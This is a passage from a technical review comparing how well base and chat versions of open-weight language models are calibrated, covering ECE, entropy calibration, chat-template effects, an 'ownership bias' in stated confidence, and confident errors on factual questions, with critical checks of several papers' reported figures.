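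The order of the analysis also matters. Oh and Hwang found exceptions under ECE and switched to SCE, found exceptions under the minimum and switched to option letters, and called the combination with no exceptions "stricter". Anyone who tries enough combinations may find a uniform one. However, other teams using letters and ordinary ECE also found higher error in chat models, which supports the result. The uniformity therefore seems to come more from the letters than from SCE. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than theirs, that post-training reliably damages the probabilities on option letters and less reliably damages those on option text.

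### Fifteen pairs and entropy-based confidence

In May 2026, Moore, Roberts and colleagues tried many more ways of measuring confidence in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*. They compared 15 pairs with 1 to 13 billion parameters: two sizes of Llama 2, three of Llama 3, two versions of Mistral 7B, two sizes each of Gemma and Gemma 2, and four of Falcon 3. They measured calibration on MMLU, 504 reading comprehension questions, and about 420 general knowledge questions that psychologists had previously asked older adults. The general knowledge set has multiple-choice and open-answer versions that cover the same facts.

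Each prompt contained two solved examples. The chat models received their official template, and the researchers began their replies for them so that the first token each model generated was part of the answer. This set-up is easier for both checkpoints than a bare question.

Most of their confidence scores use entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For a set of tokens $V$ with probabilities $p(v)$, the normalized entropy is

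$$-\frac{1}{\ln |V|}\sum_{v \in V} p(v)\ln p(v).$$

Normalized entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and 1 when all tokens are equally likely. Moore and colleagues computed it over the whole vocabulary, the answer letters, the 5 to 100 most likely tokens, and the smallest set of tokens that covers a given share of the probability. They also used the top probability and the number of tokens in that smallest set. Confidence is one minus the uncertainty.

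Few of these scores can be read as the probability of being right, which limits what their calibration error means. Suppose two hypothetical models each have a 32,000-token vocabulary and are right 70% of the time. The base model assigns 0.70 to its chosen letter and 0.10 to each of the other three, while the chat model assigns 0.97 to its choice and 0.01 to each of the others.

| Confidence score | Base score | Base error | Chat score | Chat error |
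|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen letter | 0.70 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| One minus entropy over the letters | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| One minus entropy over the vocabulary | 0.91 | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.28 |

The base model is perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense, but the entropy over the letters makes the overconfident chat model look better. A rise or fall in the error of an entropy score therefore doesn't directly measure a change in overconfidence. These results are safest to treat as a check on whether the direction of the gap stays the same under a different score.

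### ECESweep and the paired tests

The number of bins affects ECE. Too few bins let overconfident and underconfident answers cancel out, and too many inflate the error by chance. Moore and colleagues used ECESweep, a method Roelofs and colleagues published in 2022 that chooses the number of bins from the data. It starts with two bins and adds more as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. For example, suppose accuracy is 0.5 and 0.9 with two bins, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.95 with three, and 0.4, 0.65, 0.6 and 0.95 with four. The drop from 0.65 to 0.6 suggests that the bins have become too small, so ECESweep uses three.

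This reduces the bias from binning, but the two checkpoints of a pair may end up with different numbers of bins. The method also assumes that accuracy should rise with confidence. If a checkpoint's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, it may fail this condition at two bins, which ends the sweep almost immediately.

The comparison of base and chat checkpoints uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test on each score. The test takes the difference in error within each of the 15 pairs, ranks the differences by size, and checks whether those in one direction outweigh those in the other. Because it uses ranks, one extreme model can't dominate the result. The test assumes that the pairs are independent, but they are not fully independent because, for instance, the four Falcon 3 pairs come from one developer's release.

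On the multiple-choice version of the general knowledge questions, tuning significantly increased error on many of the scores. Every model still had an ECE of roughly 0.1 or less on at least one score, but with about seventeen scores this isn't a demanding standard. The chat versions of Mistral 7B v0.1, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B were much worse than most other models on nearly every score.

The probability of the chosen letter was the most erratic measure of confidence. It was well calibrated for most models but badly calibrated for the chat versions of every Llama 2 and Mistral model. Those two families use similar chat templates, so a formatting problem could explain the pattern, and post-training may not be responsible for all of it.

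Chat models were not systematically more or less accurate than base models on multiple-choice questions, so accuracy doesn't explain their rise in calibration error. Moore and colleagues also checked whether models were less sure on the questions that had divided human respondents. On nearly every score, the chat models' uncertainty followed human disagreement less closely than their base models' did.

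### Open answers

Results were more mixed for open answers. The prompt asked for a short answer in curly brackets. Two people judged each answer, and a third settled disagreements. Moore and colleagues computed the scores over the whole output, over the part before the closing bracket, and over the first token. The choice of span matters for a matched pair because base models often keep going after the answer and write further questions, which an average over the whole output would include.

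On some of these scores, calibration improved significantly after tuning. The chat models were also significantly less accurate than the base models on the open questions (p = 0.017), so better answers can't explain the improvement. Lower accuracy could even have caused it. If a base model has an average confidence of 0.5 and is right 60% of the time, a drop in accuracy to 50% closes the gap without making the model's confidence any more informative.

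One of the open-answer scores is also hard to interpret. It is one minus perplexity, where perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Perplexity is at least 1, so the score is at most 0 and can't serve as a probability without conversion. The improvement on open answers is best taken as a sign that the gap depends on the type of answer, not as evidence that post-training helps.

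Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models to judge or state their own confidence, using P(True) and verbalized confidence. Neither Oh and Hwang nor Moore and colleagues did this, and neither examined explanations. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) covers three matched pairs that wrote out reasons for their answers. Instruction tuning changed the models' confidence and made the wording of the reasons less varied, but it did not improve calibration.

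### Entropy calibration in longer text

Less varied text suggests a more concentrated distribution over what to write next, and there is a notion of calibration for this that needs no right answers. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, proposed it, and Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, applied it to Llama and Qwen models and their chat versions. A model is entropy calibrated when the entropy of the text it generates equals its log loss on human text:

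$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat Y \sim \hat p}\bigl[-\log \hat p(\hat Y)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim p^*}\bigl[-\log \hat p(Y)\bigr]$$

The entropy calibration error is the average negative log probability a model assigns to its own continuations of a prompt, minus the average it assigns to human continuations, usually measured per token. A positive error means that the model is underconfident and its text tends to be incoherent, while a negative error means that it is overconfident and its text tends to be repetitive.

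Suppose people continue a sentence with one of two words equally often. A model that gives each word 0.5 has an entropy of 0.69 and a log loss of 0.69, so its error (entropy minus log loss) is 0. If training sharpens the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, entropy falls to 0.33 and log loss rises to 1.20, so the error is −0.88.

Entropy calibration resembles ordinary calibration but measures error by log loss instead of by whether answers are right. It is weaker in one respect, because it only requires average entropy to match average log loss, while ordinary calibration must hold at every level of confidence. A model that is overconfident on half its prompts and underconfident on the other half can still be entropy calibrated.

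Cao and colleagues tested base models from Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a story or a programming solution and had it generate up to 1,024 more, using 5,000 examples of each kind. The base models' entropy was well above their log loss, and the difference grew as the text got longer. Braverman and colleagues had found the same upward drift in older models. Errors accumulate because a model that generates one odd token has to continue from it.

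Larger models were hardly better on ordinary text. Cao and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which a generation goes wrong whenever the language model emits a token it saw only once in training. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common token is proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, the chance of emitting such a token scales as $m^{1/\alpha - 1}$, where $m$ is the amount of training data. Word frequencies in ordinary text have $\alpha$ close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0 and more data barely helps.

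| Text | $\alpha$ | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.918 | 0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

Cutting the error to a tenth takes ten billion times as much data with an exponent of −0.10 and about a thousand times as much with −0.33. Three kinds of text are too few to confirm the theory, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge, but the fit is reasonable.

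On long text, the base model is too uncertain, so post-training can help. This differs from the usual picture of a well-calibrated base model and an overconfident chat model. In Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, instruction tuning lowered entropy and reduced the error, but it raised log loss, meaning the chat models gave human text a lower probability. Lowering the sampling temperature to between 0.95 and 0.8, which concentrates probability on likely tokens, had the same effects. In the largest chat models, the correction went too far and left entropy below log loss. Cao and colleagues plot the errors of each pair without tabulating them, so the size of the improvement is only roughly known.

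The same sharpening could account for both results. By concentrating probabilities, post-training would make a base model that is about right on option letters overconfident, and would move one that is too uncertain over a thousand tokens towards the right level. However, post-training also teaches a model to write like an assistant, in a style that differs from that of a Wikipedia article or an amateur story. Some of the rise in log loss may reflect this change of style rather than misjudged probabilities.

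In Llama 3, by contrast, instruction tuning seemed to increase the error. Cao and colleagues suspect that the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, was misconfigured, because other users had reported problems with these models. They ran the same code for every family and hoped to redo the Llama 3 plots once someone had fixed the fault. Pythia has no chat version, so the finding that instruction tuning reduces the error comes from two families out of three.

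## Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 on MMLU, with and without the chat template

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran six matched pairs on MMLU to separate the effect of the chat template from that of post-training. The pairs covered Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen3 at 4 and 30 billion, and Gemma 3 at 4 and 27 billion.

The base checkpoint answered a plain prompt that contained the question, four lettered options and the word "Answer:". The chat checkpoint answered the same plain prompt and a version in its own template, with the question in the user's turn and "Answer:" at the start of the assistant's turn. No prompt contained solved examples, and confidence came from the probabilities of the four letters. Each cell below gives results for the base checkpoint, the chat checkpoint on the plain prompt, and the chat checkpoint in its template, in that order.

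| Pair | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 → 68.8 → 69.1 | 0.066 → 0.118 → 0.167 | 0.171 → 0.189 → 0.200 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 → 78.6 → 79.3 | 0.057 → 0.080 → 0.109 | 0.123 → 0.141 → 0.142 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 → 69.8 → 73.0 | 0.042 → 0.240 → 0.242 | 0.171 → 0.239 → 0.246 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 → 82.1 → 83.2 | 0.040 → 0.113 → 0.137 | 0.114 → 0.128 → 0.143 |
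| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 → 57.0 → 58.1 | 0.062 → 0.384 → 0.421 | 0.197 → 0.381 → 0.416 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 → 74.4 → 74.5 | 0.103 → 0.223 → 0.245 | 0.142 → 0.226 → 0.245 |

Every chat run was more accurate than its base checkpoint but worse calibrated on both measures. On average, post-training raised ECE by 0.131 and accuracy by 3.7 points. Adding the chat template raised ECE by another 0.027 and accuracy by another 1.1 points. With the template, the ECE gap between chat and base checkpoints ranged from 0.05 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.36 for Gemma 3 4B.

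Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that post-training does most of the harm to calibration and that the chat template adds to it. That fits Qwen3 and Gemma 3 well. In Qwen3 4B, post-training added 0.197 to the ECE and the template added 0.002. In Llama 3.1, however, the template raised the ECE about as much as post-training did, by 0.049 against 0.051 in the 8B pair and 0.029 against 0.022 in the 70B pair. The 70B model's Brier score hardly changed with the template, so the template's effect on that model is less certain than the ECE suggests. The templated prompt also includes an instruction to answer the question, while the plain prompt only introduces a question "with answer", so some of the template's effect may come from this wording.

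### Which answers the scores count

According to the paper, the scores cover the probabilities of all four options, each counted as a separate prediction. The figures for Gemma 3 4B can't have come from that calculation.

Gemma 3 4B answered 58.14% of questions correctly with its chat template. Suppose it put all its probability on one letter for every question. If only the chosen answer counts, ECE and Brier score are both 1 − 0.5814, or about 0.419. If all four options count, each wrongly answered question has errors on two options (full confidence in a wrong letter and none in the right one) and no error on the other two, so both scores halve to about 0.209. The published ECE of 0.421 and Brier score of 0.416 are close to the first figure.

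A model could do worse than 0.209 on the four-option Brier score by being certain whenever it is wrong and as unsure as possible whenever it is right. A right answer with 0.25 on each option contributes 0.1875, and a certain wrong answer contributes 0.5, so the limit at this accuracy is

$$0.5814 \times 0.1875 + 0.4186 \times 0.5 \approx 0.32.$$

If the probabilities of the four letters need not sum to 1, the limit rises to about 0.35, still well below 0.416. The chat checkpoint's run on the plain prompt also exceeds both limits. No other pair does, but Gemma 3 27B in its template scores 0.245 on both measures, close to the 0.255 that a fully polarized model would get under chosen-answer scoring and far from the 0.128 it would get under four-option scoring.

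The appendix to the paper by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gives the prompts and further results, but doesn't specify whether ECE was computed on the chosen answer alone or on all the options. The paper's ACL Anthology page lists a PDF and a checklist, but no code. The letter-probability table most likely scores only the chosen answer, as most studies do. The base checkpoints' low ECE would then be genuine rather than a result of averaging in wrong options that were easy to rule out.

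The number of questions is also unstated. Fifteen of the 18 accuracies are exact multiples of 1/285, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so those runs probably used 285 questions, five from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The three exceptions are all Gemma 3 chat runs. On 285 questions, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy gain from the template is one more right answer, 197 instead of 196. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of very roughly 0.05 by chance, so most of the base checkpoints in the table may have no real calibration error. The gaps for Qwen3 4B and both Gemma 3 pairs are far too large to be due to chance.

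An earlier study, *Mind the Gap* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense, 2025), tested three of the same pairs on all 14,042 MMLU test questions. It also gave no solved examples and used a plain prompt for base checkpoints and the chat template for chat checkpoints.

| Pair | Base ECE, 2025 | Chat ECE, 2025 | Gap, 2025 | Gap, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.033 | 0.100 |
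| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.012 | 0.049 | 0.037 | 0.052 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.017 | 0.204 | 0.186 | 0.360 |

The direction is the same and the gaps are smaller. The Gemma figure of 0.204, at an accuracy of 57.8%, is close to the 0.211 that a fully polarized model would get under four-option scoring, although the formula in the 2025 paper counts only the chosen answer. Each paper seems to describe the method the other used. That would account for a factor of about two, but the figures for the Llama 3.1 8B chat checkpoint differ by a factor of more than four, so the prompts or the choice of questions must also matter.

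*Mind the Gap* is mainly about one such prompt detail, whether the space after "Answer:" belongs to the prompt or to the token that contains the letter. The figures above come from runs that joined the space to the letter. With the space in the prompt, the ECE of the Gemma 3 4B base checkpoint rises from 0.017 to 0.074, while the chat checkpoint stays at 0.20. For Llama 3.1 70B, the choice reverses the comparison on other question sets. Across two sets of school science questions, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, the chat checkpoint had a higher ECE than the base checkpoint on four of the five with the space in the prompt, but a lower ECE on four of the five with the space joined to the letter. The differences were at most 0.02, but Llama 3.1 70B also has the smallest gap in the 2026 table, and a gap that small can evidently depend on where the space goes.

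### Families and sizes

In the 2026 results, the calibration gap is largest for Gemma 3 and smallest for Llama 3.1, among both the smaller and the larger models. Within each family, the gap is smaller for the larger model. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, September 2026) measured the chosen-answer ECE of chat checkpoints on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, and found a similar order.

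| Chat checkpoint | ECE on MedMCQA |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.504 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.380 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.301 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.372 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.324 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.273 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.206 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.231 |

ECE falls with size in both Gemma and Qwen, though this is a loose check because the Qwen and Llama generations differ from those in the MMLU test. When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding ECE to accuracy gives its average confidence. On MMLU with the chat template, average confidence is about 1.00 for Gemma 3 4B and 0.99 for 27B, 0.97 for both Qwen3 models, and 0.86 and 0.90 for the smaller and larger Llama. The larger models were about as confident as the smaller ones and were right more often. Two sizes per family are too few to establish a scaling law, and the larger releases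 may also have gone through different post-training.

Luo and colleagues also show that a single temperature can correct most of the calibration error in Gemma 3 4B. They fitted a temperature for each model without an answer key, by matching the chat checkpoint's probabilities to those of its base. The two checkpoints often chose different answers (in a wider pool of pairs, the median was 29% of the medical questions). They gave those questions less weight in the fit, depending on how much support the base checkpoint and some other pretrained models gave to the chat checkpoint's choice. The fitted temperature cut the ECE of Gemma 3 4B from 0.504 to 0.029, while an older method that ignores all the disagreements cut it to 0.092. The model's choices stayed the same, so nearly all of the error was in the size of the probabilities.

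The gap between base and chat checkpoints can reverse in the same families on another kind of task. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tests models on sorting messages by what the writer wants. Of eight matched pairs, five had a higher ECE after post-training and three had a lower one. In those three, the ECE fell from 0.396 to 0.329 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.220 to 0.085 for Qwen2.5 3B, and from 0.173 to 0.066 for Qwen2.5 7B. Their base checkpoints had a far higher ECE than any base checkpoint did on MMLU. The prompts had no examples, so the base checkpoints may have struggled with the answer format, as they did in the tests by He and colleagues.

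### Asking for the confidence

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated the comparison with P(True), a stated percentage and a verbal scale, asking about each of the four options in turn. Each cell gives the ECE of the base checkpoint, then of the chat checkpoint without and with its template.

| Pair | P(True) | Stated percentage | Verbal scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 → 0.28 → 0.23 | 0.35 → 0.65 → 0.51 | 0.32 → 0.38 → 0.44 |
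| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.03 → 0.07 → 0.11 | 0.17 → 0.21 → 0.41 | 0.27 → 0.32 → 0.45 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.16 → 0.23 → 0.21 | 0.45 → 0.58 → 0.65 | 0.41 → 0.50 → 0.54 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.13 → 0.23 → 0.19 | 0.40 → 0.58 → 0.68 | 0.36 → 0.46 → 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.02 → 0.58 → 0.65 | 0.46 → 0.71 → 0.71 | 0.35 → 0.54 → 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.04 → 0.24 → 0.32 | 0.52 → 0.55 → 0.68 | 0.34 → 0.53 → 0.46 |

The chat checkpoint was worse calibrated than its base in all 36 comparisons, with or without the chat template. The template had a mixed effect. It lowered the ECE of P(True) for Llama 3.1 8B and both Qwen3 models, of stated percentages for Llama 3.1 8B, and of the verbal scale for Gemma 3 27B. The gain for Qwen3 30B is doubtful because its Brier score on P(True) rose slightly, from 0.183 to 0.190.

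These figures are on a different scale from the letter probabilities. Only one option in four is right, so a model that gave full confidence to every option would have an ECE of 0.75, and Gemma 3 4B comes close to that. The base checkpoints' stated percentages have an average Brier score of 0.34, much worse than the 0.19 they would get by always saying 25%. Only their P(True) beats that baseline on average, at 0.16. So base checkpoints' good calibration extends to P(True) in some models, but not to confidence expressed in words or numbers, which they had little training to produce.

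The percentages also differ somewhat from what a user would see. Longer labels tend to get lower probabilities, so Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each candidate's probability with its probability in a neutral prompt without the question, then took the candidate with the best corrected score. If "100%" is likely in any context and "70%" becomes much more likely when the question is included, the method can return 70% even though the model would have written 100%.

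*SupportCal* allows a fairer comparison of stated confidence and letter probability, because it scores both on the answer a model chose. Luo and colleagues had chat checkpoints write an answer together with a confidence, and the stated confidence was usually worse calibrated than the letter probability. For Mistral 7B, the ECE was 0.53 for stated confidence and 0.37 for letter probability. The gap was smaller for Gemma 3 27B, at 0.33 against 0.30, and Qwen2.5 14B was a small exception, at 0.26 against 0.27.

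### The assistant's turn and the user's turn

P(True), percentages and verbal scales all require a proposed answer. In the runs above, that answer was in the assistant's turn, as if the chat checkpoint had given it. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved the same answer into the user's message, confidence fell for every model and every method. They call the difference an ownership bias. The table gives the score with the answer in the assistant's turn minus the score with it in the user's, averaged over the six chat checkpoints.

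| Method | Confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | +0.158 | +0.098 | +0.088 |
| Stated percentage | +0.181 | +0.179 | +0.195 |
| Verbal scale | +0.268 | +0.261 | +0.252 |

For confidence and the Brier score they used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test on paired answers. ECE is a single number for a whole dataset, so they resampled the data 1,000 times and computed the difference in each resample. At the 1% level, all 18 differences in confidence and all 18 in Brier score were significant, as were 15 of the 18 in ECE. The size of the differences varied greatly. The confidence of Llama 3.1 70B differed by only about 0.02 for both stated percentages and the verbal scale, while that of Qwen3 30B differed by 0.35 for stated percentages and 0.46 for the verbal scale.

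The inflation was most visible among wrong answers, many of which received a confidence near 0 in the user's turn and up to 0.6 in the assistant's. The confidences in the four options of one question should add up to 100%, but depending on the method they averaged 135% to 243% with the answer in the user's turn and 198% to 315% with it in the assistant's. The second range is not strictly a contradiction, because each of the four prompts contains a different record of what the assistant answered, and a model that takes its own past answer as evidence may reasonably give all four a high confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues offer much the same explanation, that the model trusts its own generation process. That trust is misplaced here because the experimenters wrote the answers, and the model would not have chosen at least three of the four.

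The paper describes the speaker as the only difference between the two prompts, but the printed prompts also differ in wording. On the percentage and verbal scales, the assistant version asks about "your answer" and the user version about "the answer", and the opening instruction differs too. Some of the effect may therefore come from the word "your", which would still be an effect of apparent ownership, though not purely of the template. The result does count against the expectation that sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with users, would raise confidence in the user's answers.

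The effect also appeared when the question listed no options. Confidence rose by an average of 0.08 to 0.20, depending on the task and method, on school maths problems, TruthfulQA and MMLU with the options removed. The rise was very small for some larger models on the maths problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a closed model, also showed the effect on MMLU, with rises of 0.08 to 0.22.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found a related effect in Gemma 3 12B. The model chose between two latitudes for a city, received either advice attributed to another model or no advice, and then gave a final answer. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was still visible in its own turn and 32.5% of the time when that answer was replaced with "xx". Its confidence in the first answer was also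 higher when that answer was visible. This supports the general idea but not the specific claim about ownership, because hiding the answer removes the information along with the attribution.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense later cited the ownership bias as one way the conversational format itself causes miscalibration. The bias can hardly explain the 0.027 that the template added to the ECE of letter probabilities, since the assistant's turn contains no answer when those probabilities are read.

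Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend putting the model's answer into a user message before asking how likely it is to be right. This lowered the average ECE from 0.29 to 0.19 for P(True), from 0.61 to 0.43 for percentages and from 0.50 to 0.24 for the verbal scale. After this change, the chat checkpoint had a lower ECE than its base in nine of the 18 combinations of model and method. Five of those nine were on the verbal scale, where the Qwen3 results look too good. Qwen3 4B has a Brier score of 0.06 on that scale, while a model that was always certain and had Qwen3 4B's accuracy of 73% would score 0.135. To reach 0.06, Qwen3 4B would have to separate right options from wrong ones almost perfectly when asked in words, despite having picked the wrong letter on more than a quarter of the questions.

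## Mistral, Qwen, Llama and OLMo pairs on short factual questions

Confidence is easy to read on multiple-choice questions, because the model chooses among four known tokens, the option letters. Most people ask chat models questions without options, and the answer is then a name, a date or a phrase of several tokens. Two 2026 studies tested matched base and chat pairs on such questions. *BaseCal*, from January, covers three pairs from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. In September, Huang and colleagues published results for five pairs from the Mistral, Llama and Qwen families. Both studies found much worse calibration in the chat checkpoints, but some of the figures in the September study contradict one another.

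### What an averaged token probability measures

The geometric mean that Huang and colleagues use and the plain average in *BaseCal* differ most when one token is much less likely than the rest. Short factual answers often look like this. Once a model has written the start of "Guillermo", the rest of "Guillermo del Toro" follows almost automatically, so nearly all the doubt about which person to name sits in the first token. If that token has probability $p_1$ and the other tokens of a $T$-token answer have probabilities close to 1, then

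$$\text{geometric mean} \approx p_1^{1/T}, \qquad \text{plain average} \approx 1 - \frac{1-p_1}{T}.$$

For a four-token name, this gives:

| Probability of the first token (and of the whole name) | Geometric mean | Plain average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.974 | 0.975 |
| 0.5 | 0.841 | 0.875 |
| 0.1 | 0.562 | 0.775 |

The two scores are close when the model is sure and diverge when it is guessing. Both are well above the probability of the whole name, which is what pretraining rewards a model for getting right. But a base checkpoint also spreads some probability over different wordings of the same answer, so the probability of any one wording understates the chance that the answer is right. These two effects may roughly cancel in base checkpoints, but nothing guarantees it. A low ECE on an averaged score is therefore a finding about particular models and questions, and doesn't follow from the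 pretraining objective.

Answer length also changes what a cut-off means. A geometric mean of 0.95 requires a first-token probability of at least 0.95 for a one-token answer, 0.81 for a four-token answer and 0.66 for an eight-token answer. The two checkpoints of a pair share a tokenizer, so this has little effect on comparisons within a pair as long as both reply with a bare name. Comparisons between families need more caution because their tokenizers split names differently.

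### Five pairs on PopQA and TriviaQA

Huang and colleagues tested Mistral 7B, Mistral Nemo 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B on 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. Every prompt included an instruction to reply with only the name of the entity. The base prompts also included two solved examples, and the chat prompts used each model's own template. All checkpoints generated greedily, taking the most likely token at each step. Each table cell gives the base figure, then the chat figure.

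| Pair | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Wrong answers with confidence of 0.95 or more | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52.3 → 41.6 | 0.097 → 0.378 | 97 → 1,366 | 14.1 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 57.7 → 47.6 | 0.017 → 0.264 | 56 → 560 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3 → 45.6 | 0.018 → 0.262 | 38 → 596 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.9 → 37.9 | 0.042 → 0.400 | 50 → 1,768 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 51.0 → 43.4 | 0.066 → 0.371 | 104 → 2,061 | 19.8 |

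The calibration gap is between 0.24 and 0.36. For Llama 3.1 8B, it is more than twice the gap of 0.10 that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found on MMLU with option letters. The chat checkpoints were 8 to 11 points less accurate than the base checkpoints in these runs, which accounts for part of the gap.

Confident errors are wrong answers that pass a confidence cut-off such as 0.95. They rose from 0.5% or less of all questions in the base checkpoints to between 2.5% and 9.3% in the chat checkpoints. The increase looks large as a multiple partly because the base counts are so small.

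Huang and colleagues also counted the right answers above the cut-off, which shows how far a confidence of 0.95 could be trusted. In every base checkpoint, 96% or 97% of the answers above the cut-off were right, consistent with that confidence. The figure fell to 89% for the Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo chat checkpoints, 77% for Qwen3 14B, 75% for Mistral 7B and 74% for Qwen3 8B. The multiples in the table arose because the chat checkpoints gave two to four times as many answers above the cut-off, and those answers were 3 to 10 times as likely to be wrong. For Qwen3 8B, the factors were 3.6 and 9.9.

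To check the automatic grading, two annotators independently judged 500 of the confident errors, 100 from each pair, without knowing which model had written them. They confirmed 493 as plainly false. The other seven were near misses, such as giving Woodstock instead of Blenheim Palace as Winston Churchill's birthplace. The audit covered only answers above the confidence cut-off, so the name matching may also have rejected some correct answers below it, which would inflate the ECE of either checkpoint.

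Most of the 500 errors were ones a person might also make. In 44% the model named something closely related to the right answer, and in 32% something more famous or typical. The Qwen3 8B chat checkpoint, for example, gave Saskatoon, the largest city in Saskatchewan, as the province's capital instead of Regina, with a confidence of 0.987. In another 15% the model confused contemporaries, and in 9% it gave an invented date or a similar-sounding name. Some errors were stranger, such as the Mistral 7B chat checkpoint naming Guillermo del Toro as the director of *Star Wars* with a confidence of 0.992.

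### The chat weights on a plain prompt

Huang and colleagues reran three chat checkpoints without their chat templates and counted the confident errors, to separate the effect of the new weights from that of the template.

| Pair | Base checkpoint | Chat weights, plain prompt | Chat weights, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 (13.7 times) | 1,630 (25.9 times) |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 (6.0 times) | 637 (35.4 times) |
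| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 (4.1 times) | 924 (10.0 times) |

The Llama pair here is Llama 3, not the Llama 3.1 of the main comparison.

Even without the template, the chat weights made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base weights. Huang and colleagues conclude that the weights account for most of the overconfidence, but this depends on whether the effects are compared as factors or as numbers of errors. The weights multiplied confident errors by more than the template did for Mistral (13.7 against 1.9) and Qwen3 (4.1 against 2.4), and by about the same for Llama 3 (6.0 against 5.9). But removing the template eliminated 49% of the confident errors that the Mistral chat checkpoint made beyond those of its base, 66% of Qwen3's and 85% of Llama 3's. A developer who wants fewer confident errors from Llama 3 would gain a lot from changing the prompt alone. The template also mattered most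 for Llama in the MMLU test by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues.

According to the paper, the chat weights received the same plain prompt as the base checkpoint, but the prompts printed in its appendix differ. The base prompt includes two solved examples and an instruction to reply with only a name. The plain prompt for the chat weights has just the question after "Q:" and an empty "A:". The factors of 4 to 14 therefore reflect both the different weights and the missing instruction and examples. A chat model that hasn't been told to be brief may reply in a full sentence, and the extra words can raise or lower an averaged score.

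### Two sets of counts for the same models

The plain-prompt test and the main comparison give different counts for the two pairs they share, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, although the counts for the base checkpoints and for the chat checkpoints in their templates should match.

| Checkpoint | Main comparison | Plain-prompt test |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B base | 97 | 63 |
| Mistral 7B chat | 1,366 | 1,630 |
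| Qwen3 8B base | 50 | 92 |
| Qwen3 8B chat | 1,768 | 924 |

Post-training multiplied the confident errors of Qwen3 8B by 35 or 10, depending on the table, and those of Mistral 7B by 14 or 26.

The counts in the plain-prompt test are the sums of an appendix breakdown that lists PopQA and TriviaQA separately, and this breakdown conflicts with the main comparison in other ways. Accuracy rises after post-training in the appendix but falls in the main comparison. In the main comparison, the Llama 3.1 8B chat checkpoint has a lower ECE than Qwen3 8B (0.262 against 0.400). In the appendix, Llama 3.1 8B has the higher ECE on both PopQA (0.388 against 0.268) and TriviaQA (0.338 against 0.215).

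The main comparison seems more reliable than the appendix. Later tests in the same paper use all the answers above the 0.95 cut-off, 5,537 from the Mistral 7B chat checkpoint and 6,965 from Qwen3 8B. These counts are close to those implied by the main comparison (5,499 and 6,908) and far from those implied by the appendix (10,603 and 11,404). The appendix row for the Mistral 7B chat checkpoint also looks like a mix-up. Pooled over the two datasets, its accuracy (47.6%), ECE (0.282) and number of confident errors (1,630) exactly match those Huang and colleagues report for the same checkpoint after they trained it for one more epoch of DPO themselves. The plain-prompt test may therefore compare the Mistral base with a model that Mistral AI never released.

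Some of the appendix figures for the Mistral 7B base checkpoint on PopQA are inconsistent. In the breakdown, 99% of the answers above the cut-off are correct, compared with only 6% of those below it. With this split and an ECE of 0.045 over ten equal-width bins, the Brier score could be at most about 0.13, but the appendix gives 0.182.

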